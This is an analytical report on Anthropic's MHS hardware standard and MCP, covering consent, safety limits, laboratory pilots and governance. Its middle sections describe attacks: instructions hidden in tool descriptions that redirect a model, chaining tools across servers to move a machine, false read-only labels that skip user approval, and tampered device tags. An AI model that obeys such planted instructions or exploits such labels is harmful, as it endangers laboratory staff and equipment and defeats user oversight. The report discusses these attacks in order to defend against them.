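Under MCP, hosts should get the user's consent before calling a tool. This works reasonably well when the call deletes a file, because the user can read the file's name and decide. A request to move an arm to x = 412, y = 80 is much harder to judge, especially for someone who can't see the bench. elmerdata.ai similarly argues in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* that the person needs the relevant evidence, enough time to evaluate it and a real ability to refuse.

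Requiring consent also makes it harder to run experiments overnight, which is one of the main attractions of automation. According to noze, Claude often stopped during QuEra's laser work to ask for confirmation before steps it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments sat paused until morning. QuEra's team preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough. A laboratory could avoid the delay by having someone on call, but a person who gets 40 requests a night will probably start approving them without reading them.

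As an alternative, elmerdata.ai recommends approving a procedure and a budget of materials in advance, and having the agent ask only about meaningful departures. Someone then has to decide which departures are meaningful. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent judged that a dose-response curve fitted the data too poorly, discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration and ran the experiment again without human input. The team had designed the workflow to allow this, but its published account does not describe how the team decided which settings the agent could change or how many plates the agent could use. At the University of Washington, the agent spots the pattern in the data and a person decides whether to stop. Both laboratories used MHS, so the standard lets users choose whether an agent or a person makes such decisions.

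### Labels that enforce nothing

A host can ask for consent less often if it knows which tools are harmless. Since March 2025, MCP has let servers attach annotations for this purpose. Besides a display title, there are four, and Model Context Protocol (2026) gives a default for each:

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
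| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with things outside its own closed system | True |

The defaults are cautious. If an author leaves out all four, a client should assume that the tool can destroy something and that repeating a call is unsafe.

But every annotation is only a hint. The server sends it as data alongside the tool's name, and the protocol doesn't check it against what the tool's code does. A server could mark a tool as read-only even if it opens a valve. According to HasMCP, an unofficial glossary, clients can often approve read-only tools automatically, so the false label could also remove the user's chance to refuse. This is why the specification tells clients to trust annotations only from servers they already trust.

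Honest authors can get the labels wrong too, because software people tend to overlook the harm that reading can do. Every image from Janelia's two-photon microscope, for example, exposes the tissue to laser light, and too much can bleach the sample. elmerdata.ai notes that some measurements use up material, and argues that a laboratory should classify commands by their physical effect instead of their name. That applies to both the MHS "read" command and MCP annotations.

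Annotations also describe a whole tool, not a particular call. An MCP server might offer one general tool for writing to any MHS device, like the `write_value` example earlier. Some writes are safe to repeat and others are not, so its developer has to label the tool for the worst case, and a host that follows the label will ask the user to confirm every write, even trivial ones. Separate tools for each device would allow more accurate labels, but the model would have a longer list to search.

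MCP users have filed five proposals for new annotations. A label for tools that move something could help a host decide when to ask the user for approval, but it would still depend on the server labeling its tools accurately.

### Servers and descriptions that mislead

A tool's description can do more damage than its annotations, because the model reads the description as part of its input. A malicious author could include instructions there, such as telling the model to pass along data from another server. The user may never see these instructions, since many applications show only the tool's name.

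A server can mislead the model into moving a machine that the server itself cannot access. For example, it might return text that leads the model to move an arm through a second server, which has permission to do so. Both servers would have followed their own access rules. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) lists this kind of tool chaining among the hidden attack paths that MCP servers can create, along with excessive permissions and compromised software packages.

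MHS has the same weakness wherever it relies on text. If somebody changes a tag so that a 30 kg arm appears to weigh 4 kg, the model may plan movements that are too fast for the arm. The driver's speed limit would still apply unless that person had changed it too. A laboratory therefore needs to know where its drivers came from and who can edit them. eSecurity Planet points out that Anthropic's announcement did not detail how MHS would protect drivers from tampering, authenticate agents, restrict their permissions or log their actions.

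### Limits in the driver

QuEra says MHS enforces a device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. On a centrifuge, a bound might limit the speed to 15,000 rpm, an interlock might keep the rotor from starting while the lid is open, and an emergency stop would halt the machine whatever command it was carrying out.

According to elmerdata.ai, Virginie Ruetten of Janelia says the limits in MHS prevent an agent from accidentally applying too much laser power and bleaching a sample.

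A power limit enforced by the driver protects the sample much better than an annotation does. An annotation works only if the server's author writes it correctly and the host or the user acts on it. The driver rejects commands for excessive power even if the model has misunderstood the task and the user has approved the command without reading it.

QuEra's phrase "at the hardware interface" leaves some doubt about where the enforcement happens. If the driver is a program on a laboratory computer, a crash could stop its checks while the machine is still carrying out the last command. Equipment makers use separate circuits for this reason. Agilent's *BenchBot Robot User Guide* recommends that laboratories that combine the robot with other devices install a main emergency-stop button that cuts power to all of them at once. Such a button works even if the laboratory's computers have frozen.

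The emergency stop button also has limits. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, which covers a different robot, warns that the arm's momentum may carry it to the end of its travel. It also tells operators not to use the button as a pause, because they may be unable to resume the run, so an agent also needs an ordinary pause command. Anthropic has not said whether an MHS emergency stop cuts the power or sends a software command, so a laboratory should keep the button.

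### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

The only published test of safe behavior under MHS comes from Carnegie Mellon, according to noze. Before running the dose-response experiment, the researchers deliberately created six faults:

1. A plate was missing.
2. A plate was in place but rotated.
3. The plate reader was busy.
4. A camera was disconnected.
5. A device was unreachable.
6. An emergency stop was active.

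The system blocked all six faults before any device moved. These faults are worth testing because they are common in laboratories and several could lead to a collision. For example, an arm that tries to put a plate into a busy reader may hit the plate already inside.

Six successes are weak evidence of reliability, though. A system that blocked only 90% of such faults would still have a 53% chance of blocking six in a row (0.9⁶), and one that blocked only 61% would do so about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of faults, a team would need about 300 tests without a miss, using faults chosen at random from those that occur in practice. The Carnegie Mellon team did not choose its faults at random, so the result is better read as showing that the system can detect these six conditions.

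All six conditions also existed before the run began, so the test did not cover a plate that slips while the arm is carrying it, or a camera that fails halfway through. It also did not include a command with a value outside a device's range, which is the simplest thing for a driver to refuse. The published summaries give no figure for how often the system blocked a run when nothing was wrong. That matters because people tend to switch off a check that often stops them for no reason.

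It is also unclear how much the drivers contributed. noze attributes the result to the limits the drivers enforce, but an arm's driver could not detect a missing plate from the arm's position alone. A camera, or the software that coordinates the devices, probably helped. elmerdata.ai calls for further tests with conflicting actions, out-of-date readings and revoked access, and for the number of attempts to be published for each.

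### What a limit on one device can miss

**The driver will enforce a limit even if the number is wrong.** For example, someone might enter a laser's maximum as 50, meaning 50 milliwatts, when the driver treats the number as a percentage of full power. On a 2-watt laser, that would allow 1,000 milliwatts, 20 times the intended maximum.

A correct limit can also become wrong when the equipment changes. Suppose a driver lets an arm's shoulder turn at up to 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second. A gripper 0.6 m from the shoulder can then move at 0.6 m per second. If a technician fits a tool that reaches 0.3 m further, its tip can move at 0.9 m per second and, with the same weight at the tip, would hit something with 2.25 times the energy. The driver would still allow this because the shoulder is turning at a permitted speed. Laboratories therefore need to review limits whenever they change a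 tool, as well as when they first install the driver.

**Two movements that are each safe alone can cause a collision.** Suppose two robot arms stand 1.2 m apart and each can reach 0.8 m. An agent sends both to the point halfway between them, 0.6 m from each base. Each driver accepts its command because the point is within its arm's reach, and the arms collide.

The laboratory could limit each arm to 0.55 m, which would leave a 10 cm gap between them, but then they could not pass a plate to each other. A better solution is an interlock that lets one arm into the shared space only when the other is out of it. MHS devices share their state, so each driver could look up the other arm's position, but if both drivers check at almost the same moment, both will find the space empty and both arms will enter. If MHS turns out to support reservations, the laboratory could prevent this by treating the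 shared space as a device that only one arm can reserve at a time.

Anthropic reports that Zihao Song, a PhD student at the University of Washington, used MHS to connect a robot arm and a pipetting robot so that they could exchange plates without colliding. But Song built that integration for a particular pair of machines, and the public accounts do not suggest that MHS works out rules for safe handovers by itself.

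People and objects without drivers are a harder problem because they have no state to share. In an Anthropic experiment with robot dogs, one robot followed its instructions and ran straight toward another team. The organizer had to grab it and turn it off. A speed limit would have made the robot less dangerous, but to stop it in time, the software would have needed a sensor to detect the people and a rule for how to respond.

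**A harmful procedure can be made up of permitted steps.** A pipetting robot's driver can check that a volume is between 1 and 1,000 microliters, but it usually cannot check what is in the tube, and it has no information about why someone wants the mixture. Dangerous work may use the same volumes and temperatures as ordinary research, so tighter device limits would mostly obstruct legitimate users.

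Protection against misuse has to come from the model, which can refuse the task, and from the laboratory, which can control who uses its equipment and materials. But MHS is meant to work with any model, including one with weak safeguards. Once an agent has written a code file, the devices can also run it again without a model that could refuse. A laboratory concerned about misuse should therefore review saved scripts and restrict who can start them.

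### Who answers for the limits?

Anthropic has not published rules about who must write, approve or update the limits in an MHS driver. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* reports that QuEra's own engineers set the agent's operating limits, reviewed its work and decided what would count as success. Those engineers knew the laser well, but a laboratory that buys a robot arm and downloads a driver may have nobody with comparable knowledge.

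It would be reasonable for each party to set the limits it knows enough to set. The manufacturer can test how fast an arm can turn before its brakes fail to hold it, so it should set that limit. Whoever combines two arms should set the rules for the space between them, because neither manufacturer will know how far apart they stand. The laboratory has to be responsible for limits that depend on local conditions, such as a longer tool or a shelf of glassware, and for what the agent may do with its samples. If an agent interviews a technician and turns the answers into limits, a person should still check the numbers, because an agent can't be held responsible for an injury.

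elmerdata.ai suggests that institutions name certain people before an unattended run starts, including who can interrupt it, who reviews departures from the procedure and who investigates a disputed result. This is good advice for ordinary automation too. It matters more with an agent because the agent may choose steps that nobody wrote down in advance.

Anthropic's plans are still general, and it has given no dates for them. It says it will use the preview to build more safety evaluations with its launch partners. It is also developing a "physical safety roadmap" to extend its usage policies, and their enforcement, to the misuse of equipment. When it makes MHS open source, it intends to publish findings from the preview as part of its guidance on safe deployment. Anthropic can probably enforce its policies on people who use Claude, but it would have little power over someone who runs the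 open standard with another company's model.

### Does an MHS file count as a safety component in Europe?

European Union law may partly settle who is responsible. Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to the regulation's corrected text. TNW argues that a file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so whoever writes it may have written a regulated safety component. It adds that for high-risk categories, a manufacturer's own declaration of conformity will no longer be enough.

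The first part is plausible for some drivers. The regulation's definition of a safety component explicitly includes software. To qualify, a component must serve a safety function, its failure must endanger people, and a supplier must place it on the market separately from the machine. The machine must also be able to work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place. If a company sells an MHS driver whose speed limit protects workers near an arm, that driver could meet all these conditions.

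Many MHS drivers would not count as safety components. Janelia's limit on laser power, as Ruetten describes it, protects a sample rather than a person. If a manufacturer builds the driver into its arm, the driver is not a separate product, and the manufacturer has to assess it as part of the arm. A reference file that only describes a limit probably performs no safety function, because the driver enforces the limit. The regulation also excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory, but a standard commercial arm would not be excluded just because a laboratory bought it.

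The suggestion about outside assessment is weaker. The regulation requires an independent body to assess certain AI-based safety components, those whose own behavior evolves through machine learning. A driver that always refuses speeds above 250 mm per second does not learn, even if an AI sends the commands. It would be different if a learned system used camera images to decide how fast the arm could safely move near a person. A company that plans to sell such a driver in Europe should get legal advice before January, since no regulator or court has yet applied these definitions to MHS.

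## Do the pilots show that MHS adds something MCP lacks?

No published pilot compares MHS with MCP alone, so none directly shows whether MHS adds something MCP lacks. QuEra compared its results with a hand-written script, Carnegie Mellon with a vendor's usual installation, and Genentech with an expert's pipetting. Some of the gains are large, but each laboratory adopted MHS, a capable model and new drivers at the same time, and its staff supplied the goals and many of the corrections. Any of these could explain a gain.

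### The laser fault at QuEra

QuEra's quantum computers control individual atoms with lasers, and the atoms respond properly only if the laser's frequency is almost exactly right. QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* gives an example tolerance of 1 kHz, which is a few parts in a trillion because light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times per second.

Three components hold the laser's frequency steady. A birefringent filter makes coarse changes over a wide range, an etalon makes finer ones, and a piezo, which moves slightly when its voltage changes, makes small, fast corrections. The laser is "locked" while this feedback keeps it at the target frequency.

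The laser settles only at certain frequencies, called modes. A knock or a change in temperature can push it into the wrong one, and the piezo's range is then too small to bring it back. Returning the coarse control to its old setting doesn't help, because the laser tends to stay in its new mode. Someone has to push the coarse control past the point where that mode becomes unstable, then quickly turn it back to reach the right one. A laser in the wrong mode also holds a steady frequency and looks locked, so the last step is to check it against an absolute wavelength reference.

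QuEra had already automated recovery from common disturbances. The rarer, more severe ones needed an expert, who took 5 to 10 minutes and sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night. Four specialists had written a script that repeated the expert's steps in order, but noze reports that it worked only 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt.

### Hundreds of trials overnight

In spring 2026 QuEra began using MHS to give Claude control of a separate testbed with about $700,000 of equipment. Four instances of Claude took turns, according to noze. One proposed a way to make recovery faster or more reliable, a second wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the real laser and logged each step, and the fourth read the log and decided what to change. This cycle ran hundreds of times with nobody present.

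Claude replaced the fixed sequence with a decision tree, which chooses each step based on the instrument readings. If the frequency has barely moved, for example, the program adjusts only one or two controls. By morning the program was recovering the lock in about six seconds and succeeding in 96% of development trials.

QuEra then ran the finished program without a model in 700 timed trials that covered seven types of fault. Without any information about which fault had occurred, the program restored the lock in 695 trials (99.3%). Recovery took less than 6 seconds for most faults and 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. The program never reported a recovery that had not happened, which matters because the wrong mode can easily be mistaken for success.

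The QuEra (2026) press release attributes the five failures to a condition of the test rig, not the software. QuEra was still right to count them, since a customer's computer would be down either way. Given five failures in 700 trials, the failure rate for these faults is probably between 0.2% and 1.7%.

It is harder to tell how the program handles unplanned faults, because the trials used the same set of induced faults as the development run. But the testbed stands in a working laboratory with people walking past, and the laser also changed modes 43 times without anyone causing it. The program recovered every time, which is encouraging, although 43 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 7%. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* points out that QuEra did this work on a testbed, and customers' machines may have other faults.

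### Tuning the lock

QuEra next asked Claude to make the lock itself steadier. The feedback has 12 settings, which determine how strongly it responds to an error's size, duration and rate of change. The settings affect one another, so a person can't simply tune them one at a time. Trying every combination of just three values per setting would take 3¹² = 531,441 experiments. Claude ran 363 in 16 unattended hours. At that pace, the full set would have taken more than two and a half years.

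According to noze, the remaining error fell from 15.7 millivolts with a specialist's settings to 1.55 with Claude's. Both numbers come from the signal Claude was trying to reduce, and a feedback loop can perform worse than its own signal suggests, as when a thermostat with a faulty thermometer holds the reading steady while the room gets colder.

QuEra therefore checked the result with a phase noise analyzer, a separate instrument that the agent could not influence. The specialist also retuned the laser from scratch, without seeing Claude's settings. Claude's settings performed as well as the specialist's on the analyzer and corrected a flaw in the manual tune, a resonance near 220 kHz. This advantage is much smaller than the millivolt figures suggest, but the evidence for it is better.

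Claude's settings also kept the laser locked for longer. According to gmagazine, which reposted an article from the AI news site MarkTechPost, they held the lock for a whole 19-hour run, while the specialist's settings lost it about 1.6 times an hour, which would be about 30 times in 19 hours.

### Why accounts of the QuEra pilot differ

According to QuEra's article and press release, the four specialists spent two to three weeks on the earlier script. noze reports several months, and gmagazine also reports months. Both were summarizing accounts that Anthropic's partners wrote to accompany the August announcement, so both figures probably came from QuEra.

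QuEra has not explained the difference. The longer figure may include design and testing, or it may count labor instead of calendar time. Four people working for two to three weeks put in 8 to 12 weeks of labor, or two to three months for one person. The shorter figure is safer to use because QuEra has published it twice under its own name.

The accounts of the noise reduction also differ. QuEra's press release gives a factor of five, while the millivolt figures give a factor of ten. QuEra's article reports a fivefold reduction in the original work and a laser about ten times quieter at a second wavelength. Claude found the settings for the second wavelength from scratch in one overnight run, a job that normally takes weeks. The millivolt figures probably come from that run, since 16 unattended hours would fit an overnight run, but noze does not name the wavelength. Neither factor measures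 Claude's advantage over the specialist on the independent analyzer.

### What did MHS contribute at QuEra?

MHS let Claude read and adjust the laser's instruments within set limits. An MCP server with the same controls could have done this too. The finished program runs without a model, so a slightly slower connection during development would not have changed its recovery times.

Most of the improvement from 58% to 99.3% seems to have come from the decision tree, which the model developed through hundreds of trials and a great deal of time on the laser. QuEra did not report a trial that gave its specialists the same amount of testing or connected Claude to the laser through another interface. The tuning lacks a comparison with ordinary optimization software, which might have matched Claude. Such software can also search for good settings, as the algorithm that chose dye mixtures for the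 Japanese robot did.

The staff set the agent's limits and judged its results. They also had to diagnose faults in the physical hardware, which Claude could not do. A separate QuEra post describes guardrails the company wrote for AI agents that work on the code controlling its computers.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labor on other quantum hardware, apparently without MHS. A researcher gave GPT-5.6 Sol written instructions for running and evaluating each measurement on an uncalibrated six-qubit chip, and the model chose the settings, operated the equipment and analyzed the data. A capable model with good instructions can evidently run such equipment through other software. But the job was different from QuEra's, so the two results do not show whether MHS made QuEra's work easier.

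The strongest argument for MHS at QuEra is that its limits made the company willing to leave expensive equipment with an agent overnight. A count of the commands blocked by those limits would help show how much the limits mattered.

### Carnegie Mellon's eight hours

The Carnegie Mellon team measured how a response changes with the dose of a substance. A pipetting robot made a series of dilutions, an arm moved the plates, a plate reader measured them, and cameras monitored the process. The equipment was spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces.

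On the plate the agent discarded, the response leveled off at the high doses. The fitted curve accounted for less than 90% of the variation in the measurements (R² below 0.9). Anthropic says such experiments now run about three times faster.

Accounts differ slightly on what the team did in its eight hours. noze says it wrote the drivers and the coordinating software, while gmagazine includes everything up to the finished curve, which would mean the drivers took even less time. Both compare the eight hours with the several weeks a vendor's installation usually takes. The two jobs may not be equivalent, though, because a vendor may also provide training, support and procedures that the team did not need.

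The plate reader is the weakest evidence for MHS, although it is the most impressive part of the integration. It had on-screen controls but no programming interface, so the team had to write a custom driver, and the same code could have run behind an MCP server.

Much of the threefold speed-up may come from automation in general. Robots can start the next step at once, whichever standard carries the command, and a vendor's installation would have had the same advantage. The saving is still useful. If an experiment used to take three hours and now takes one, four experiments save as much time as an eight-hour set-up takes.

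MHS may well have helped the team coordinate devices on three computers, because it gives the devices a common way to share their state. The published results do not separate the effect of MHS from that of the agent's skill at writing drivers. The six-fault safety test described in the previous section has the same problem.

### Genentech's protein assay

Genentech automated the BCA assay, which measures how much protein is in a sample by a change in color. The result depends on accurate volumes, so the researchers asked Claude to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin (BSA), a protein that makes the liquid more viscous.

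Claude transferred dyed liquid, measured how much light each well absorbed, and compared the result with a plate an expert had prepared. The score was the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical gap between the two plates.

| Liquid | Speed Claude chose | Error against the expert's plate |
|---|---|---|
| Water | About 140 µL per second | 0.016 |
| BSA solution | 10 µL per second | 0.181 |

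Genentech's automation experts considered both speeds reasonable. But the error for BSA was 11 times as large, and the assay is meant for protein solutions. The test also could not have shown Claude doing better than the expert, because any difference from the expert's plate counted as an error.

Claude recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect liquid, but it made the bubble error described earlier worse by trying again in the same well. Bubbles change the volume a pipette draws, interfere with the sensor that finds the liquid's surface and distort the optical reading. R&D World reports that Claude mistook the resulting errors for software failures. After the staff corrected Claude, the team saved the remedy as reusable instructions.

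MHS gave Claude the same access to the robot in both the successful and the failed attempts. A tag such as "After a bubble error, move to a clean well and mix less" might have prevented the mistake, but so might the same sentence in an MCP tool's description. The pilot is good evidence that agents need operating notes, but it provides little evidence about whether a laboratory should keep them in MHS tags or in MCP tool descriptions.

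### Two smaller pilots

Zihao Song, a PhD student at the University of Washington, connected six instruments in under a week, including the time to write their drivers. That is fast for one student, but nobody has published how long a similar student would take to build six MCP servers with the same AI help.

Tetsuwan Scientific used MHS in a study of pollution in San Pedro Creek, California. When a camera detected bubbles in a tube that a robot arm was holding, the system searched the laboratory for other connected devices and sent a Slack message proposing to spin the tube gently in a centrifuge. Claude had failed to find a physical remedy for bubbles at Genentech, but Tetsuwan's own platform may have supplied the necessary knowledge in this case.

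This use of discovery is also the pilots' clearest example of something MHS adds. An agent using MCP alone could have suggested the centrifuge only if someone had already connected its server. MHS would not have this advantage in a small laboratory where every device is already connected.

Tetsuwan also used 9,143 dispenses to improve its software's predictions of pipetting precision. noze reports that the predictions were about 12% more accurate than the manufacturer's specification, and more accurate in 31 of 45 runs, with a p-value of about 0.001. A sign test on 31 wins and 14 losses gives 0.016. The reported figure would make sense if about four of the 14 were ties, which the test leaves out. Even at 0.016, the software probably predicts precision better than the specification, but this result does not compare MHS with anything.

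### An experiment that would separate MHS from MCP

A better test would keep the model, devices and tasks the same and change only the connection. Luebbert and colleagues took a similar approach when they asked several AI agents to retrieve genetic sequences from a virus database, then repeated the task after adding a deterministic retrieval tool. Accuracy rose to nearly 100%, and because the task had not changed, the tool probably caused the improvement.

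For MHS, two setups would not be enough. If MHS drivers contained careful limits and notes while the MCP servers had neither, MHS could win simply because its developers had written more down. A third setup solves this:

| Setup | Connection to each device | Limits and operating notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCP | MCP server calls the manufacturer's interface | Whatever the developers normally include |
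| Matched MCP | MCP server calls the manufacturer's interface | The same ones as in the MHS drivers |
| MHS through MCP | MCP server calls an MHS driver | In the MHS drivers |

Comparing MHS with ordinary MCP would show what a laboratory gains by switching, and comparing it with matched MCP would show how much of that gain requires MHS.

All three setups could use a pipetting robot, an arm, a plate reader and an incubator, with colored water in place of samples. The agent would prepare dilutions, move plates and recover from a missing pipette tip. At least one task should require devices to exchange data quickly, such as labeling each camera image with the position of a moving stage. Shared state was the strongest reason for a separate layer in earlier sections, so leaving out such a task would bias the test against MHS.

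To compare set-up time, different teams with similar experience should build the setups, because a team that has connected a robot once will be faster the second time. The researchers would count the hours until the first correct run, including the time spent writing drivers. They would then replace the incubator with another manufacturer's model and time the change. Using a ready-made driver should be a separate test because it measures the benefit of work somebody else has already done.

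**Errors** would include wrong volumes, missed steps, false reports of success and requests for human help. Small differences in error rates would take many runs to detect. If one setup failed 10% of the time and another 5%, the researchers would need about 435 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three setups would take about 1,300 runs, or about nine days of continuous operation at 10 minutes per run.

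The researchers should count the unsafe commands the model issues separately from those that reach a device. An MHS driver might block every unsafe command without changing how many the model issues. Simulators could replace the devices and record commands without carrying them out. Test cases could include a request for 60 °C, a plate already in the reader and a reply that is lost after a dispense. The researchers should also count the safe commands each setup refuses, because a driver that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

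Some unsafe commands should come from a script that bypasses the MCP server. The limits in matched MCP would not apply to these commands, but the limits in an MHS driver should still apply. Because this gives MHS a built-in advantage, the researchers should report this part of the test separately. The advantage matters a great deal to a laboratory that runs scripts, but very little to one that sends every command through MCP.

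Building the MCP versions would take little work compared with the pilots. If Carnegie Mellon could write its drivers in about eight hours, a team there could probably build MCP versions in a few days. For now, only participants in the research preview can run the MHS side of the comparison. noze reports that Carnegie Mellon's drivers will be published, which would give other laboratories a starting point.

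## How open is each standard, and who controls it?

Anthropic describes MCP as an open standard and plans to make MHS open source. "Open" can mean that a standard works with any company's AI model, that anyone can read its text, that its license lets anyone use, copy and change it for free, or that more than one company decides how it changes.

A standard can be open in some of these ways without the others. A company could publish a text and still charge for the right to build products from it, or give everything away and still decide every change alone. In early December 2026, MCP and MHS compare as follows:

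| Sense of "open" | MCP | MHS |
|---|---|---|
| Works with any model | Yes; major rivals supported it by December 2025 | Yes, according to Anthropic in August 2026, but no published pilot names a model other than Claude |
| Public text | Yes, since November 2024 | No |
| Free license | Yes, open source since November 2024 | Promised, with no date or license named |
| Governed by more than one company | Partly; a foundation has hosted it since December 2025, but Anthropic staff have the final say | No plan announced |

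Anthropic's promise to open-source MHS covers only the text and the license. Manufacturers would be free to use the standard but would have no guaranteed say in the next version.

### How MCP spread to Anthropic's rivals

MCP began as an internal project to solve a problem Anthropic's own teams had, according to Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, in the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) launch announcement. MCPowered's *Anthropic MCP* dates the public release to 25 November 2024. The release included software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building clients and servers, and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub that developers could copy and adapt.

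Model Context Protocol (2025) reported that by December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot could all use MCP servers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, says the protocol grew quickly because it was open from the start, which let GitHub and Microsoft help build it. GitHub has an interest in praising a project it contributes to, but its explanation is convincing, because OpenAI probably would not have built on a protocol that it needed a competitor's permission to read.

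MCP's SDKs had more than 97 million monthly downloads when Anthropic donated the protocol in December 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic put the figure above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. MCP's release announcement that day reported close to half a billion for the four main SDKs, and more than a billion total downloads each for the Python and TypeScript versions.

These figures show rapid growth, but they do not measure how many people use MCP, because automated systems often download a library again each time they test or deploy a program. A company that did this 200 times a day for one product would account for about 6,000 downloads a month. Some companies give more direct evidence of use. In the July announcement, Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, says agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service. Microsoft says MCP lets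 its Foundry platform scale from dozens of integrations to thousands.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, almost all of this use is in the cloud, not on factory floors or in medical devices. MCP's record shows that companies will adopt an open AI protocol from a competitor, but it is little help in predicting how fast equipment makers will.

### Who decides what goes into MCP?

The current governance system predates the donation. In July 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) set out three ranks of maintainer and a public process for proposals. Maintainers look after particular components, such as an SDK. Core Maintainers steer the specification, and Lead Maintainers make the final decisions. Anyone can propose a change, but a working group or the Core Maintainers must sponsor it before formal review.

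On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) gives the price of founding platinum membership as $350,000. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Bloomberg also joined at that level. The fund's board controls its budget, recruits members and approves new projects, but each project controls its own technical direction, so the fee does not buy a vote on MCP.

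Eight people now make up MCP's Core Maintainer group, including its two Lead Maintainers. Under the governance rules of Model Context Protocol, their places belong to them personally, so they would keep them if they changed jobs. Their employers still matter to anyone asking who controls the protocol:

- David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, the Lead Maintainers, both work for Anthropic. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion in April.
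- Peter Alexander also works for Anthropic and Kurtis Van Gent for Google, according to Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*.
- Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) lists Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft, Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Clare Liguori of AWS.
- Paul Carleton is the eighth member.

Anthropic therefore employs at least three of the eight, including both Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision and who appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose a change to the governance rules, so staff from the other companies cannot take away the veto. A change also needs the votes of six of the eight and the approval of a Linux Foundation company, so Anthropic's staff cannot rewrite the rules alone.

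The donation thus changed less than the phrase "neutral home" suggests. Anthropic said at the time that MCP's governance would stay the same.

The license gives other companies stronger protection. New contributions to MCP's code and specification come under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including in commercial products. Contributors keep the copyright in their own work. If Anthropic's maintainers blocked a change that everyone else wanted, the other companies could copy the specification and develop it under another name. This is a last resort because it might split the protocol into incompatible versions. But the possibility gives the Lead Maintainers a good reason to compromise, because the other companies include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

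Other companies already shape the protocol in practice. AWS contributed Tasks, the extension for long-running jobs. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the new release process, which Van Gent of Google wrote up. New versions will normally come out on the last Tuesday of March and September, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Every new feature must be final two and a half months before release, which gives companies time to see what is coming and test their products.

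### Joining the MHS preview

Laboratories and manufacturers have to apply to join the research preview to use MHS. The same restriction covers the MHS version of Strands Robots, although the library itself is open source.

TNW reports that Anthropic intends to open-source MHS when the preview ends. The company has not said when that will be, which license it will choose, or whether a foundation will take over the standard. As of early December, more than three months after the announcement, there appears to be no public release, license or governance plan.

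The choice of license matters more to a manufacturer than to a researcher who only wants to try MHS. Apache 2.0, for example, includes permission to use contributors' patents that cover their contributions. Without similar terms, a company could build MHS into a machine and later face a demand for patent royalties.

Shared governance of MHS may take a while, as it did for MCP. MCP got a formal governance model eight months after its release, and Anthropic donated it more than a year after release. Anthropic has not said whether MHS will be governed the same way. HHMI Janelia helped develop MHS, so Anthropic may not be making every decision alone, but neither organization has published how they divide the work.

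Anthropic gives safety as its reason for not yet opening the standard. It first wants to build safety evaluations and develop good practices with its partners. According to Strands Agents, access is limited while Anthropic and Janelia validate the safety design.

This is a good reason to restrict working drivers. If a driver fails to enforce a limit in an unusual situation, someone could get hurt, and Anthropic can correct the fault more easily while it knows who is using the driver. Early publication is also hard to undo, because manufacturers may build a flawed version into machines that stay in use for years. MCP's developers had to rewrite code when the protocol dropped its handshake, and fixing a robot arm in a customer's factory would be harder.

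Safety is a weaker reason to withhold the text. A specification cannot operate equipment until someone writes software from it, and people outside the preview might find faults that the partners miss. The published SiLA 2 and OPC UA standards already describe ways to command equipment, so keeping MHS private does little to stop someone who wants to misuse a machine. Anthropic could publish a draft marked as unfit for real equipment and continue to restrict the drivers.

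### The critics' complaints

Programmers discussing the announcement online raised a similar objection, that nobody should need permission to read a standard. One contrasted MHS with USB and with CAN, a network that connects the electronics in cars.

It is normal to develop a standard in private at first, as happened with USB. But several large hardware and software companies developed USB together, so no single company controlled who saw the drafts. The complaint about MHS will become more serious as the preview continues, because manufacturers are already building support for a specification that their customers cannot check.

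Another commenter suspected Anthropic of using the delay to train its models on MHS, so that only Claude would be ready for it on release day. The commenter offered no evidence, and Anthropic's announcement does not mention training. AWS, which develops its own AI models, is also in the preview, but the terms on which participants may use the text are not public.

Even if the suspicion is right, the advantage might be small. Models are supposed to learn how to use each device from the device's reference file, so a capable model should need little special training. Experience with physical faults, such as the bubbles at Genentech, is probably more useful, and Anthropic could gain that through its partnerships even if it published the text.

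Once MHS is public, researchers could look for an advantage from early access by testing several models on the same equipment on release day and again six months later. They would also run the tasks through ordinary MCP tools to control for general differences between the models. If Claude led by more on MHS than on MCP at first, and that extra lead then shrank, early access would be a likely explanation.

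### How committed are the hardware partners?

Anthropic's announcement names ten companies that might bring MHS to equipment or to the software that runs it. Their commitments vary:

| Stage in August 2026 | Company | Product or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping | None | |
| Building | Amazon Web Services | Strands Robots library |
| Building | Automata | LINQ laboratory platform, to handle instrument errors |
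| Building | Hugging Face | LeRobot robotics library |
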